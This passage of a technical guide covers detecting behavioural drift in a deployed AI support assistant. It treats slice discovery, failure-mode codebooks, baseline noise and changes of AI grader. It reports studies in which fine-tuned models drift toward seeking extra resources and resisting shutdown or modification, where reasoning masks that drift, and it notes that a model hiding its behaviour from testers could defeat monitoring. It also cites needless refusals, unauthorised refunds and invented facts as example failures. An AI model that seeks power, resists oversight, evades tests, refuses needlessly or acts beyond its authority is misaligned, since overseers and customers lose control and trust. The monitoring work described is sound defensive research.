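$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the model's probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is its original prediction, $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are its predictions after forcing the concept to absent and to present, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model is 80% sure that a bird is medium-sized and 90% sure that it is a waterbird. If forcing "medium size" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, and forcing it to present raises it to 95%, then *T* is 0.2 × 1.03 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.22. A concept scores 0 if forcing it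 either way leaves the prediction unchanged. The method averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

2. It clusters the wrong images by their scores on those concepts, using a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. Two extra terms in the training objective push images in the same cluster to share both their true concepts and their predicted ones, so that a cluster collects images with the same mistake.

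3. It forces concepts again, this time to see which ones would move an image out of its cluster. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's description.

Konforti and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with known error groups. For each group, they took the best-matching cluster and checked how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. On bird photographs, the share was 83% with one way of training the model, compared with 62% for *Domino*. On pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add up, the share was 100%, compared with 41% for *Domino*. CB-SLICE also found an unplanned failure in the digit task: the model misread a right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. These tests used image classifiers, and the method needs a full set of concept labels, which the operator of a language model rarely has.

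*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding patterns in a language model's errors with a person's help. In its example, GPT-5 answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north. This might be an isolated mistake, or the model might generally assume that colder places are further north. GPT-5 also said that moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going south, which fits the second explanation. To find more such errors, an algorithm picks further examples, a person says whether each fits the pattern, and the algorithm uses the answers to choose the next ones.

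Zhang and colleagues simulated this on a collection of online comments, using the internal activations of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Asking for labels on the comments the algorithm was least certain about worked best. With 250 labels out of a possible 12,504, it recognised comments in a "disagree" group, which reflects readers' reactions, with 85.8% accuracy. Groups with a distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to recognise. The result is promising, but people had already defined these groups, so the experiment shows only that mapping a slice takes few labels once someone suspects it exists. The accuracy figure is also hard to judge without knowing how common the group is. If 80% of comments lay outside it, always answering "no" would be 80% accurate.

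Slices can also guide testing after a known change. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, studied a coding agent on 500 real software issues. They described each run by ten signals from its log, such as the share of turns spent on testing, and used an evolutionary search to divide the issues into slices. Issues in a slice had to have similar signals and, as far as possible, the same outcome. Muse and colleagues then made four changes to the agent:

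| Change | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls in place of text commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In the last row, the agent's overall resolution rate rose by 25 percentage points, but a fifth of the slices still got worse. Some of those losses may be noise, because a slice holds only 5 to 19 issues and a single extra failure counts as a regression. The way the slices were built adds to this, because if every issue in a slice was resolved before the change, a random flip can only make that slice look worse.

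To find the damaged slices without rerunning everything, CASPER runs one to four issues from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by the apparent effect. On Muse and colleagues' summary measure, this ranking beat a random order by 8–49%. The ranking was generally better with more issues per slice, but that means rerunning more of the 500 issues. Four from each of 52 slices is 208.

Slice discovery has two weaknesses for drift monitoring. First, an algorithm that searches thousands of possible groups will find some with many errors by chance, so the operator should confirm each slice on fresh data and account for the number of slices tested. Second, it finds groups on which the system already performs badly. The next update may break a scenario that works perfectly today, such as identity checks before a refund, and the operator will be tracking that scenario only if product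 knowledge or hazard analysis identified it.

Clustering can also miss a group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training makes networks insensitive to variation that seems irrelevant to the task, so a network's internal representation may not separate images by how the machine took them, even if those differences cause the errors. Likewise, a text representation that mainly captures topic may not separate calm refund requests from furious ones.

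### Naming the failure modes

Failure modes should describe how the assistant fails, since the scenario types already record what the conversation was about. Huang and colleagues note that software which clusters failures by the wording of the question tends to group them by topic, so they add a description of the error to each question before clustering. The model that names each cluster is also given similar questions that the system got right, which keeps the name from being too broad. Human graders benefit too from examples that fall just outside a category. For instance, "invented fact" is easier to apply if its definition includes a clumsy but accurate statement of the returns policy as an example of what does not count.

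An operator can write the list by hand or have a language model derive it from a collection of failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* takes the second approach. Its ErrorMap procedure gives an analyst model each wrong answer along with the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The analyst model lists what a correct answer needed, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and labels the first major error. For example, when asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described the drug's uses but left out the inactive ingredients. The analyst model labelled this "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

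ErrorMap then passes the labels in batches to a model that proposes up to 25 categories, revises them as more batches arrive and reviews the final list. It assigns every label to one category from this list. Repeating the process within a category produces subcategories.

ErrorAtlas has 17 categories of failure, derived from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The largest category is leaving out something the task required, at 15.6% of failures, followed by misreading the specification, at 11.5%. Factual errors account for 5.7% and inappropriate refusals for 1.4%. On three benchmarks meant to test knowledge and reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were mostly slips such as miscounting or omitting a required element. A list based on the benchmarks' descriptions would probably not have given those slips much space.

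Tests of ErrorMap give mixed evidence on how far an operator can trust such a list. A second model preferred the assigned category to a random alternative 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because a random alternative is often plainly wrong. More worryingly, when the analyst's prompt was reworded, a manual review of 100 pairs of original and new labels found that 25% named different errors. The categories were more stable than the individual labels. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample, ErrorMap recovered 88% of the original categories. With a smaller model and half the original sample, it recovered 52%, including eight of the ten most common.

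ErrorAtlas could also hide some drift, because its "Inappropriate Refusal" category includes the opposite mistake as a subcategory, "Failure to Refuse Disallowed". If an assistant swung from refusing too much to refusing too little, the category's total count could stay the same. Like *CapTrack*, ErrorAtlas has no clear place for unauthorised actions. An induced list is useful for finding failures that nobody expected, but a person should edit it and add dangerous failures that haven't happened yet.

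Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, tested what happens to the categories when a different model does the labelling. They had Qwen3.5-27B criticise the individual steps in other models' reasoning about supplied documents, without giving it any categories. Software grouped more than 30,000 criticisms into 138 clusters, leaving 14% unclustered, and people merged the clusters into eight categories. Pham and colleagues then had Gemma-4-31B criticise the same steps and matched each of its criticisms to the nearest of the original clusters. For the four categories of faulty inference, the shares were:

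| | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a stated rule | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Reverses a logical or causal relation | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Claims more than the premises support | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Misreads the argument | 21.7% | 25.7% |

When Pham and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with Gemma, people arrived at the same eight categories, but with different shares. An operator who replaced Qwen with Gemma as the labeller between two months would see reversed reasoning fall by half in a system that hadn't changed. Part of the gap may come from the automatic matching rather than from Gemma's judgement, but an operator who changed labellers couldn't tell whether it did. The two models differed by at most three points on the other four categories, which concern the use of evidence.

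### Keeping the counts comparable

Each failure should be assigned to one category. If the assistant invents a returns policy and then issues an unauthorised refund under it, one grader may record an invented fact and another an unauthorised action, so the grading instructions need a rule for such cases. ErrorMap records the first major error, while a business worried about harm might record the most serious one. However, if unauthorised actions take precedence, a rise in them can make invented facts seem to fall. Where overlaps are common, graders can also note every failure mode present and use the single category for the main count.

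The list also needs an "other" category, because a new kind of failure won't have a name yet. ErrorMap forbids its model to create vague categories such as "Other", but allows "Other" when assigning failures to the finished list. ErrorAtlas's breakdown by category puts 0.8% of failures in "Other", though the main text counts only one case. If "other" goes from 4 of 160 failures to 20, someone should read all 20. They may have nothing in common, but if they all promise a callback that the company doesn't offer, the list needs a new failure mode. A steady "other" count is less informative, because graders often put an unfamiliar failure in the nearest existing category. Reading a few items from every category each month helps catch these.

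The definitions, examples and precedence rules together form a codebook, which the operator should give a version number and freeze before comparing any periods. The codebook is worth writing carefully because its definitions can help a model notice failures as well as name them. When Pham and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B their category definitions, its score for spotting faulty steps (F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms) rose from 68.8 to 77.5 out of 100.

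When the codebook has to change, the operator also needs to relabel the baseline. Suppose the operator adds "false promise of a callback" in month three and finds 25 cases. That might be a new problem, or the assistant might have been making such promises all along while graders passed them as successes. To find out, the operator has to apply the new codebook to all 2,000 stored conversations from month one, because relabelling only the 160 recorded failures would miss every case that used to count as a success. The operator therefore has to keep the conversations, as far as privacy rules allow, and not just the monthly totals.

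### Fine and coarse categories

Fine categories are more useful to whoever has to fix the problem, but they divide the same failures into smaller counts. The support assistant produces 160 failures a month. Four failure modes across ten scenario types make 40 combinations, with an average of four failures each, and a rise from four to eight could easily happen by chance. As a rough guide, a category needs about 23 failures in the baseline month to give the operator an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

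Graders also apply fine distinctions less reliably than coarse ones. Pham and colleagues had three AI judges label every reasoning step. The judges agreed unanimously on whether a step was faithful to the documents in 79.2% of cases, and on the error category in 62.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 81.5 for detecting faulty steps and 72.1 for naming the fault, while Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 and 58.5. The test favoured hard cases because Pham and colleagues built it from examples on which the judges disagreed. But two trained human annotators also agreed less on the category (0.75) than on whether a step was faulty (0.82), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

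Coarse categories give larger and steadier counts, but they can hide changes, as overall accuracy does. Most operators will do best to have graders record the fine label, run the routine tests on perhaps five to ten broader groups, and check the fine labels when the tests show a change in one of those groups. Two kinds of failure should share a group only if they cause similar harm and need similar repairs. A small programme could group needless refusals with formatting errors if both mostly just make the customer try again, although a prompt change might fix one and not the other. Unauthorised refunds need their own group, even if none occur in some months.

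## Measuring the baseline and its noise

Once the codebook is frozen, the operator can measure a baseline by running the probe set through the assistant and grading the answers. Suppose 80 of 100 gift-card answers are right. A second run the next morning might give 77 or 84 even though nothing has changed. Until the operator knows how much scores usually vary between such runs, a score of 74 next month will be hard to interpret.

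The score moves because a model answers the same question differently from run to run, because the 100 questions are only a sample of what customers might ask, and because the grader makes mistakes.

### Separating the sources of noise

Setting a model's temperature (how randomly it picks each next word) to zero makes its answers more repeatable, but not identical. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, or about seven different texts in 30 runs, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

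Differences in wording between runs are often harmless, but whether the answer is right can vary too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), a forerunner of the drift study, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. The two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31 of them.

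Repeats make it possible to separate this variation from the effect of which questions are in the set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation between questions data noise. If $p_q$ is the chance that the assistant gets question *q* right, the variance of a single graded answer is

$$\text{total} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_q)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\,[\,p_q(1-p_q)\,]}_{\text{prediction}}$$

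Suppose the assistant always gets 60 of the 100 questions right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its expected score is 80. The total variance is 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from the questions and 0.10, the prediction variance, comes from the model. A run will typically score about √(100 × 0.10) ≈ 3.2 points away from 80, and two runs will typically differ by about 4.5 points. The operator can estimate the prediction variance from two runs. Their results will differ on about 20 of the 100 questions, a share of 0.20, and half of that share is the prediction variance.

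Averaging four runs would cut the 3.2 points to 1.6. Averaging runs is enough if the operator only wants to know whether the assistant has changed on these 100 questions. A claim about gift-card questions in general also has to allow for noise from the choice of questions, which can only be reduced by adding more questions.

Asking the same questions before and after a change makes the measured difference less noisy, because a hard question is hard both times and most of its difficulty cancels out. For two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the difference at 6 points when scores aren't paired by question. Pairing them lowers it to 4 points, and also averaging repeated answers to each question lowers it to 1–2 points.

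To measure the grader's inconsistency, the operator has it grade the same stored answers twice. In the drift study, Kaplan regraded 600 replies, and 98.5% got the same label. In the earlier study, grader inconsistency accounted for 8% of the variance of a score on one model and 12% on another.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much graders disagree with one another. On answers to prompts from a safety benchmark, disagreement among three AI graders accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. This is compatible with Kaplan's result, which concerns how often one grader disagrees with itself. An operator who keeps the same grader avoids most of the disagreement between graders when comparing two months, but the failure rate still depends on which grader the operator chose. In Messing's safety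 and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored choices such as which grader to use were 53–70% too small.

### Paraphrases and other clusters

Rephrasing each question several ways is a cheap way to enlarge a probe set, but it adds less information than it seems to. An assistant that misunderstands one version of a question about expired gift cards will probably misunderstand the others. If each question has *m* versions, and results on versions of the same question have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of

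$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 30 questions, six versions of each and a correlation of 0.4 between versions of the same question, the factor is 3, so the 180 prompts give as much information as 60 independent ones. Kaplan measured factors from 0.9 to 3.0, depending on the model and the comparison.

The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all the paraphrases and repeated answers for each one. It then recalculates the difference between the two periods. After repeating both steps 10,000 times, it reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. In live traffic, several conversations with one customer form a cluster, so the program resamples whole customers instead.

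Ignoring clusters can make a tiny study look large. Kaplan points to a published misalignment test with only eight questions. A researcher who collects thousands of replies to them still has a sample of eight if the aim is to describe the model's behaviour in general.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan's drift study puts these pieces together and then tests whether the result can detect a change of known size. It uses two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before giving an answer, while Llama 3.1 8B always answers directly. Each model faces three batteries, which are probe sets that each target one tendency:

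- Self-interest (30 questions, six paraphrases each) covers whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. A reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned.
- Oversight (30 questions, six paraphrases each) covers whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A reply can accept, accept with conditions or refuse, and only accepting counts.
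- Harmful requests (35 single questions from HarmBench, a standard benchmark) covers whether the model refuses or complies.

A larger Llama model assigns the categories. In a check of 60 replies to all three batteries, it agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. However, Kaplan labelled only 20 of the 60, and an AI assistant labelled the full set.

The first step is a null test, in which every version of a model answers every prompt twice. Both samples come from the same version, so any difference between them is noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 cases for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

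Null tests can also expose faults in the test software. In the earlier study, Kaplan included a speed-up method that, in theory, leaves a model's output distribution unchanged, so a measured difference would point to a bug. This check exposed two bugs during development.

To test whether the instrument responds to real drift, Kaplan induced drift by fine-tuning. Each round used 6,000 medical questions and answers, with a chosen share of the answers subtly harmful and the rest correct. Kaplan compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning changes behaviour even when the data are harmless. For example, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

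At a dose of 100%, Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned self-interest answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% after correct advice. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 78.6% to 62.3%, while oversight barely moved. The instrument had registered the dose, and Kaplan could then split the noise in each self-interest comparison by source:

| Harmful share compared with 0% | Grader | Model's randomness | Uneven change across questions |
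|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% | 16% | 84% | 0% |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% | 7% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% | 3% | 82% | 15% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% | 2% | 73% | 25% |
| Llama, 75% | 2% | 96% | 1% |
| Llama, 100% | 2% | 84% | 14% |

A more consistent grader would hardly have improved precision, so the money was better spent on more questions.

Precision also depended on each model's baseline score. The smallest change in self-interest that the instrument would detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5–8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8–11 points for Llama. The unmodified Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on, and Llama about 63%. Yes-or-no results vary most near 50%, so Llama's answers had about five times the variance of Qwen's with reasoning on. For the harmful-request battery, which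 had 35 questions and no paraphrases, the smallest detectable change was 11–23 points. Halving any of these detectable changes takes four times as many questions.

When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Llama after correct medical advice scored 2.2 points below the unmodified model on self-interest, with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2, so the bound is 8.6 points. Reporting only "no significant change" would have misled anyone who cares about a five-point drop, because the interval includes one. For Qwen with reasoning on, the bound at the 75% dose was only 2.9 points. That bound is probably somewhat too narrow, because Kaplan ran the two versions on different servers, and readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

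A bound is most convincing when the operator decides beforehand how large a change would matter. Kaplan set a tolerance in advance for the earlier study, 0.3 on a seven-point scale, but calculated the drift study's bounds after the experiments.

A preliminary run over seven tendencies determined which batteries to use. The overall aligned rate fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, but it fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. Kaplan then wrote new questions for both, and the self-interest drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a category because it showed a large effect. An operator who sees a jump in one of forty combinations of scenario and failure mode should therefore expect a smaller jump on new questions.

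### Reasoning can hide drift

The 75% dose looked harmless when Qwen reasoned before answering. Kaplan switched the reasoning off and asked the same fine-tuned model again. The table gives the change in self-interest, in points, relative to the model trained on correct advice:

| Harmful share | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
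| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

A change of about 30 points nearly vanished when the model, with the same weights, reasoned before answering. Similarly, at the 75% dose, 42% of its answers to new medical questions were harmful with reasoning off, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

A little reasoning hid most of the change. Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. At the 75% dose, the self-interest drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, although most of the 256-token runs were cut off before the reasoning was complete. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence left a drop of about 15 points. This suggests that text before the answer has some effect even when it contains no reasoning,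 but only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear.

One worrying possibility is that the model reasoned its way to a self-interested conclusion and then wrote an innocent answer. Kaplan graded the end of the reasoning separately and found this combination in fewer than 2% of replies. A ceiling effect is also possible, because reasoning raises every version's score and leaves less room for differences, but this can't account for 30 points.

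Readings of the model's internal activations agreed with the reasoning-off results. At the 75% dose, the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But the readings were not specific to harm, because correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

Kaplan tested two small models and caused the drift deliberately, usually with one training run per dose. The training examples contained no reasoning, which may be why the change showed mainly in direct answers. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points, so the drift was not limited to medicine. On Qwen with reasoning turned on, the effect was only 6 points and did not hold under a stricter treatment of unclear replies. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides drift as well in the large models that most companies use, or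 after an ordinary provider update.

Separate baselines for each reasoning setting are worth the extra testing. If the support assistant uses full reasoning at night and a short budget at busy times, a test with full reasoning may miss a change that daytime customers encounter. Comparing one setting with the other's baseline would cause a false alarm. Even the model trained on correct advice went from 97% aligned with a long reasoning budget to 84% with none, which would look like a 13-point drift.

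The operator also needs a rule for runs that never reach an answer. Kaplan's main experiments discarded runs that used up their token budget and asked again, and the later experiments suggest this hid some of the drift. After 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, the unmodified Qwen showed no change in self-interest but left 55 of 790 prompts unanswered, compared with none after 100 correct exchanges. The codebook should include "no answer" as a failure mode because customers would notice the missing answers.

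Kaplan also checked whether recognising a test had affected the results. Two AI graders rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they resembled tests. Within the self-interest battery, answers to the more test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others. Explicit mentions of being tested were also a poor guide to drift. They appeared in the reasoning on 11–15% of prompts for the unmodified model and the medical fine-tunes, but on 75% when the prompt contained the harmful exchanges, a condition that showed no drift. These results are mildly reassuring about accidental drift, but Kaplan had no real users' questions for comparison, and a model that deliberately hid its behaviour from testers could defeat the method.

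### When the grader changes

A baseline also depends on the grader staying the same, and providers replace AI graders as often as they replace any other model. Newer graders are not reliably better. From their comparison of old and new graders on research proposals, Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which an upgrade can change the scores:

| What changes | What the operator sees on a fixed set of items | Response |
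|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores move up or down, and the order mostly survives | Recalibrate the new scores |
| Order | Items trade places | Rescore the baseline, or keep the old grader |
| Resolution | Most items get the same score | Do not use the new grader |

The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly changed the origin, making scores more lenient. The move from Gemma 3 to 4 changed the order. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. On average it was only 0.11 stricter, which could be chance, so here too a large change barely showed in the average.

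The new version of Mistral Small was the grader that gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its scores had lost resolution, but it still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same upgrade did not cause scores to collapse on code reviews. An operator therefore has to test a new grader on their own material with their own prompt.

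Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items, some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The operator rejects the new grader if it gives more than half of the items the same score, or if it hardly separates the good items from the flawed ones. The operator then compares how the old and new versions rank the items. The rankings should differ no more than they do when one version grades the items twice. If they meet this standard but more than 10% of items switch between pass and fail, the operator recalibrates.

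After fixing these thresholds, Zhang and Yang applied the test to the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test indicated that recalibration was needed, and recalibrating cut pass/fail disagreement from 33% to 19% on a larger set. The thresholds are still provisional because they set them after seeing data from the first three upgrades. The categories also overlap. In all three upgrades, including Qwen's, the order changed more than repeat grading would explain.

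For a grader that assigns failure modes, the equivalent check is a table comparing the old version's labels with the new version's. It would show whether the new version flags more failures overall, flags different conversations, or puts nearly everything in one category.

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe in *MOSS* how the American retailer Target guards against a silent change of grader. The grader, an AI model, scores samples of Target's product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. Each run records the grader's identity, the average and median scores, the number of items scored, and the share that scored low enough to trigger an alert.

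One check compares the run with the previous seven days and warns if the average score has fallen by 1.5 points or the alert rate has risen by 15 percentage points. It also flags a sudden 2-point rise in the score, because a data fault is a more likely cause than a real improvement. A slower check compares the last seven days with the last 30 and warns at a gap of 1 point or 10 percentage points. Neither check sends alerts until the history goes back at least three days.

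These checks can't distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the recommendations, and the recorded identity may stay the same when the provider replaces the model behind it. Nesen and colleagues therefore intend them to be used alongside regular re-scoring of a fixed calibration set. In Li's tests, such re-scoring detected a real switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. Operators should also keep the original baseline, because a moving baseline eventually loses the scores from before a change. A month after a sudden drop, both of Target's windows would contain only the lower scores. Nesen and colleagues chose the alert thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly those thresholds detect a change or how often they give false alarms.

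Rewording a grading prompt can degrade grading as much as switching to a new model. Target adopted a prompt that made the output of its own grader, OpenAI's o3, easier for software to read. When Nesen and colleagues gave that prompt to GPT-5, the model's score for telling bad recommendations from good ones fell from 0.836 to 0.528, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### Whether a constant grader's biases cancel

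Kaplan argues that a drift monitor doesn't need an unbiased grader, or one more capable than the system it grades. If the grader makes the same errors before and after a change, the errors cancel in the comparison. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured failure rate is

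$$s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

and when the true rate goes from *r* to *r′*, the measured rate changes by

$$(s-f)\,(r'-r)$$

If the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, a true rise in the failure rate from 8% to 12% shows up as a rise from 11% to 14%. The direction is right, and an unchanged system still shows no change on average. But the measurement understates the four-point rise as three points, so part of the grader's bias remains.

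This works only if *s* and *f* stay the same when the system changes, and a new failure profile can change them even if the grader is unchanged. Suppose a grader never flags a good answer, and catches 90% of the support assistant's refusals, formatting errors and unauthorised actions but only 40% of its invented facts. It would catch about 134 of the 160 failures in month one and about 119 of the 160 in month two. Measured failures would fall by 11%, although the true total did not change and the failures became much more harmful. Counting each type of failure separately reduces this problem. The measured number of invented facts would rise from 8 to 20, which is too low in both months but shows the correct proportional increase.

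Kaplan offers the null test as direct evidence that the errors cancel, but it shows this only for two samples of the same model, whose answers differ only by chance. The errors may not cancel between two versions that write differently, since there is evidence that a grader's error rates can depend on which model's answers it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same AI grader mark two models' answers to biology questions. The difference *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on a Qwen model's answers and 0.09 on a Gemma model's. The gap between the two models was smaller on mathematics and could have been due to chance.

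The gap between two models can also depend heavily on the grader. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another's conversations on a ten-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.7 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the grader, but the two tied when Qwen was. Using the same grader for both models was therefore not enough to make the comparison trustworthy. Successive versions of one model will usually be more alike than these two, but a provider can change a model's style a great deal in one update.

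People can check for this by labelling a sample of answers from each version. Their labels give estimates of *s* and *f*, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such estimates to correct the measured rate:

$$r = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example above, a measured 14% gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 12%, the true figure. Reusing old labels for a new version is risky because the grader's error rates may differ between versions. If the grader caught only 60% of the new version's failures, the measured rate would be 11.6%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give 8.8%, hiding most of the rise to 12%. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction with shared error rates ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

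Kaplan accepts that no comparison will reveal a change that falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. Those blind spots may be large. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to answers, only some of which altered the quality being judged. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI graders scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should, and 0.319 for changing it when they should. A grader this insensitive would do well on a null test, and even one that gave every answer the same mark would pass perfectly.

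An operator can check the measurement by introducing a known number of failures. If the operator can't fine-tune the assistant, someone can plant invented policies in 50 of 1,000 stored answers and check that the measured rate of invented facts rises by about five points. This tests the grader but not the questions, which may never lead the assistant to invent anything.

Kaplan's argument is sound for a modest update and a single failure mode, provided someone has checked the grader on answers from both versions. It is weakest after a switch to a different model, which is when the operator most needs the comparison.

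### A checklist for a usable baseline

- Record the model version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, provider or server, grader version, grading prompt and codebook version. Keep a separate baseline for each reasoning setting in use.
- Run every probe at least twice with response caching off, on different days and through the same software that customers use. Report the difference between runs for each scenario type and failure mode.
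- Keep an identifier for each underlying question, so that the analysis can group its paraphrases and repeats.
- Grade a few hundred stored answers twice, and have people label a sample from every new version of the system.
- Set aside a fixed set of labelled items and have the grader re-score it on a schedule. Zhang and Yang suggest at least 24 items, good and flawed, for a grader in working order.
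- Plant some known failures and confirm that the measured rate rises.
- Decide how large a change would matter before looking at new data, and state the smallest change that the baseline can detect.
- Keep the answers, so that a later grader can score the baseline again.

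## Testing whether failures differ between two periods

The support assistant failed 160 of 2,000 conversations in each month, so a test on the counts for each failure mode finds a difference between month one and month two where a test on accuracy finds none.

### The chi-square test

The chi-square test compares the observed counts with those expected from an unchanged profile. Over the two months, 120 of the 320 failures were needless refusals. Each month supplied half of all the failures, so an assistant with the same profile in both months would be expected to produce 60 refusals in each. The same reasoning gives 45 formatting errors, 35 invented facts and 20 unauthorised actions. For each cell of the table, the operator squares the gap between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, divides by *E*, and adds up the results:

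$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

| | Month one | Month two | Expected in each | Added to χ² by both months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 80 | 40 | 60 | 2 × 20²/60 = 13.3 |
| Formatting error | 50 | 40 | 45 | 2 × 5²/45 = 1.1 |
| Invented fact | 20 | 50 | 35 | 2 × 15²/35 = 12.9 |
| Unauthorised action | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 × 10²/20 = 10.0 |
| Total | 160 | 160 | 160 | 37.3 |

The table has 3 degrees of freedom, because with the totals fixed, three of month one's counts determine all the others. By chance alone, the statistic would average about 3 and would reach 37.3 or more about 4 times in 100 million, so the profile has almost certainly changed.

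To see which cells contribute most to the result, the operator can divide the gap between each cell's observed and expected counts by the square root of the expected count. LibreTexts' *Examining residuals for the source of differences* recommends focusing on values above 2 or below −2. In month two, refusals are at −2.6, invented facts at +2.5 and unauthorised actions at +2.2, while formatting errors are at −0.7. *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant* (Sharpe, 2015) evaluates this method and three others, including comparing selected cells and partitioning the table into smaller ones.

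Because the test uses only the failures, it compares shares, and a share can rise just because another one falls. If refusals had dropped from 80 to 40 and nothing else had changed, invented facts would have gone from 12.5% to 16.7% of failures without becoming more common. To avoid this mistake, the operator can add a fifth row for the 1,840 successful conversations in each month. The test can then also detect a change in the number of failures. The statistic is still 37.3, now with 4 degrees of freedom, and the probability is about 1.6 in 10 million. Comparing each failure mode's rate per conversation confirms that three of them changed. Refusals fell by 3.7 standard errors, while invented facts rose by 3.6 and unauthorised actions by 3.2.

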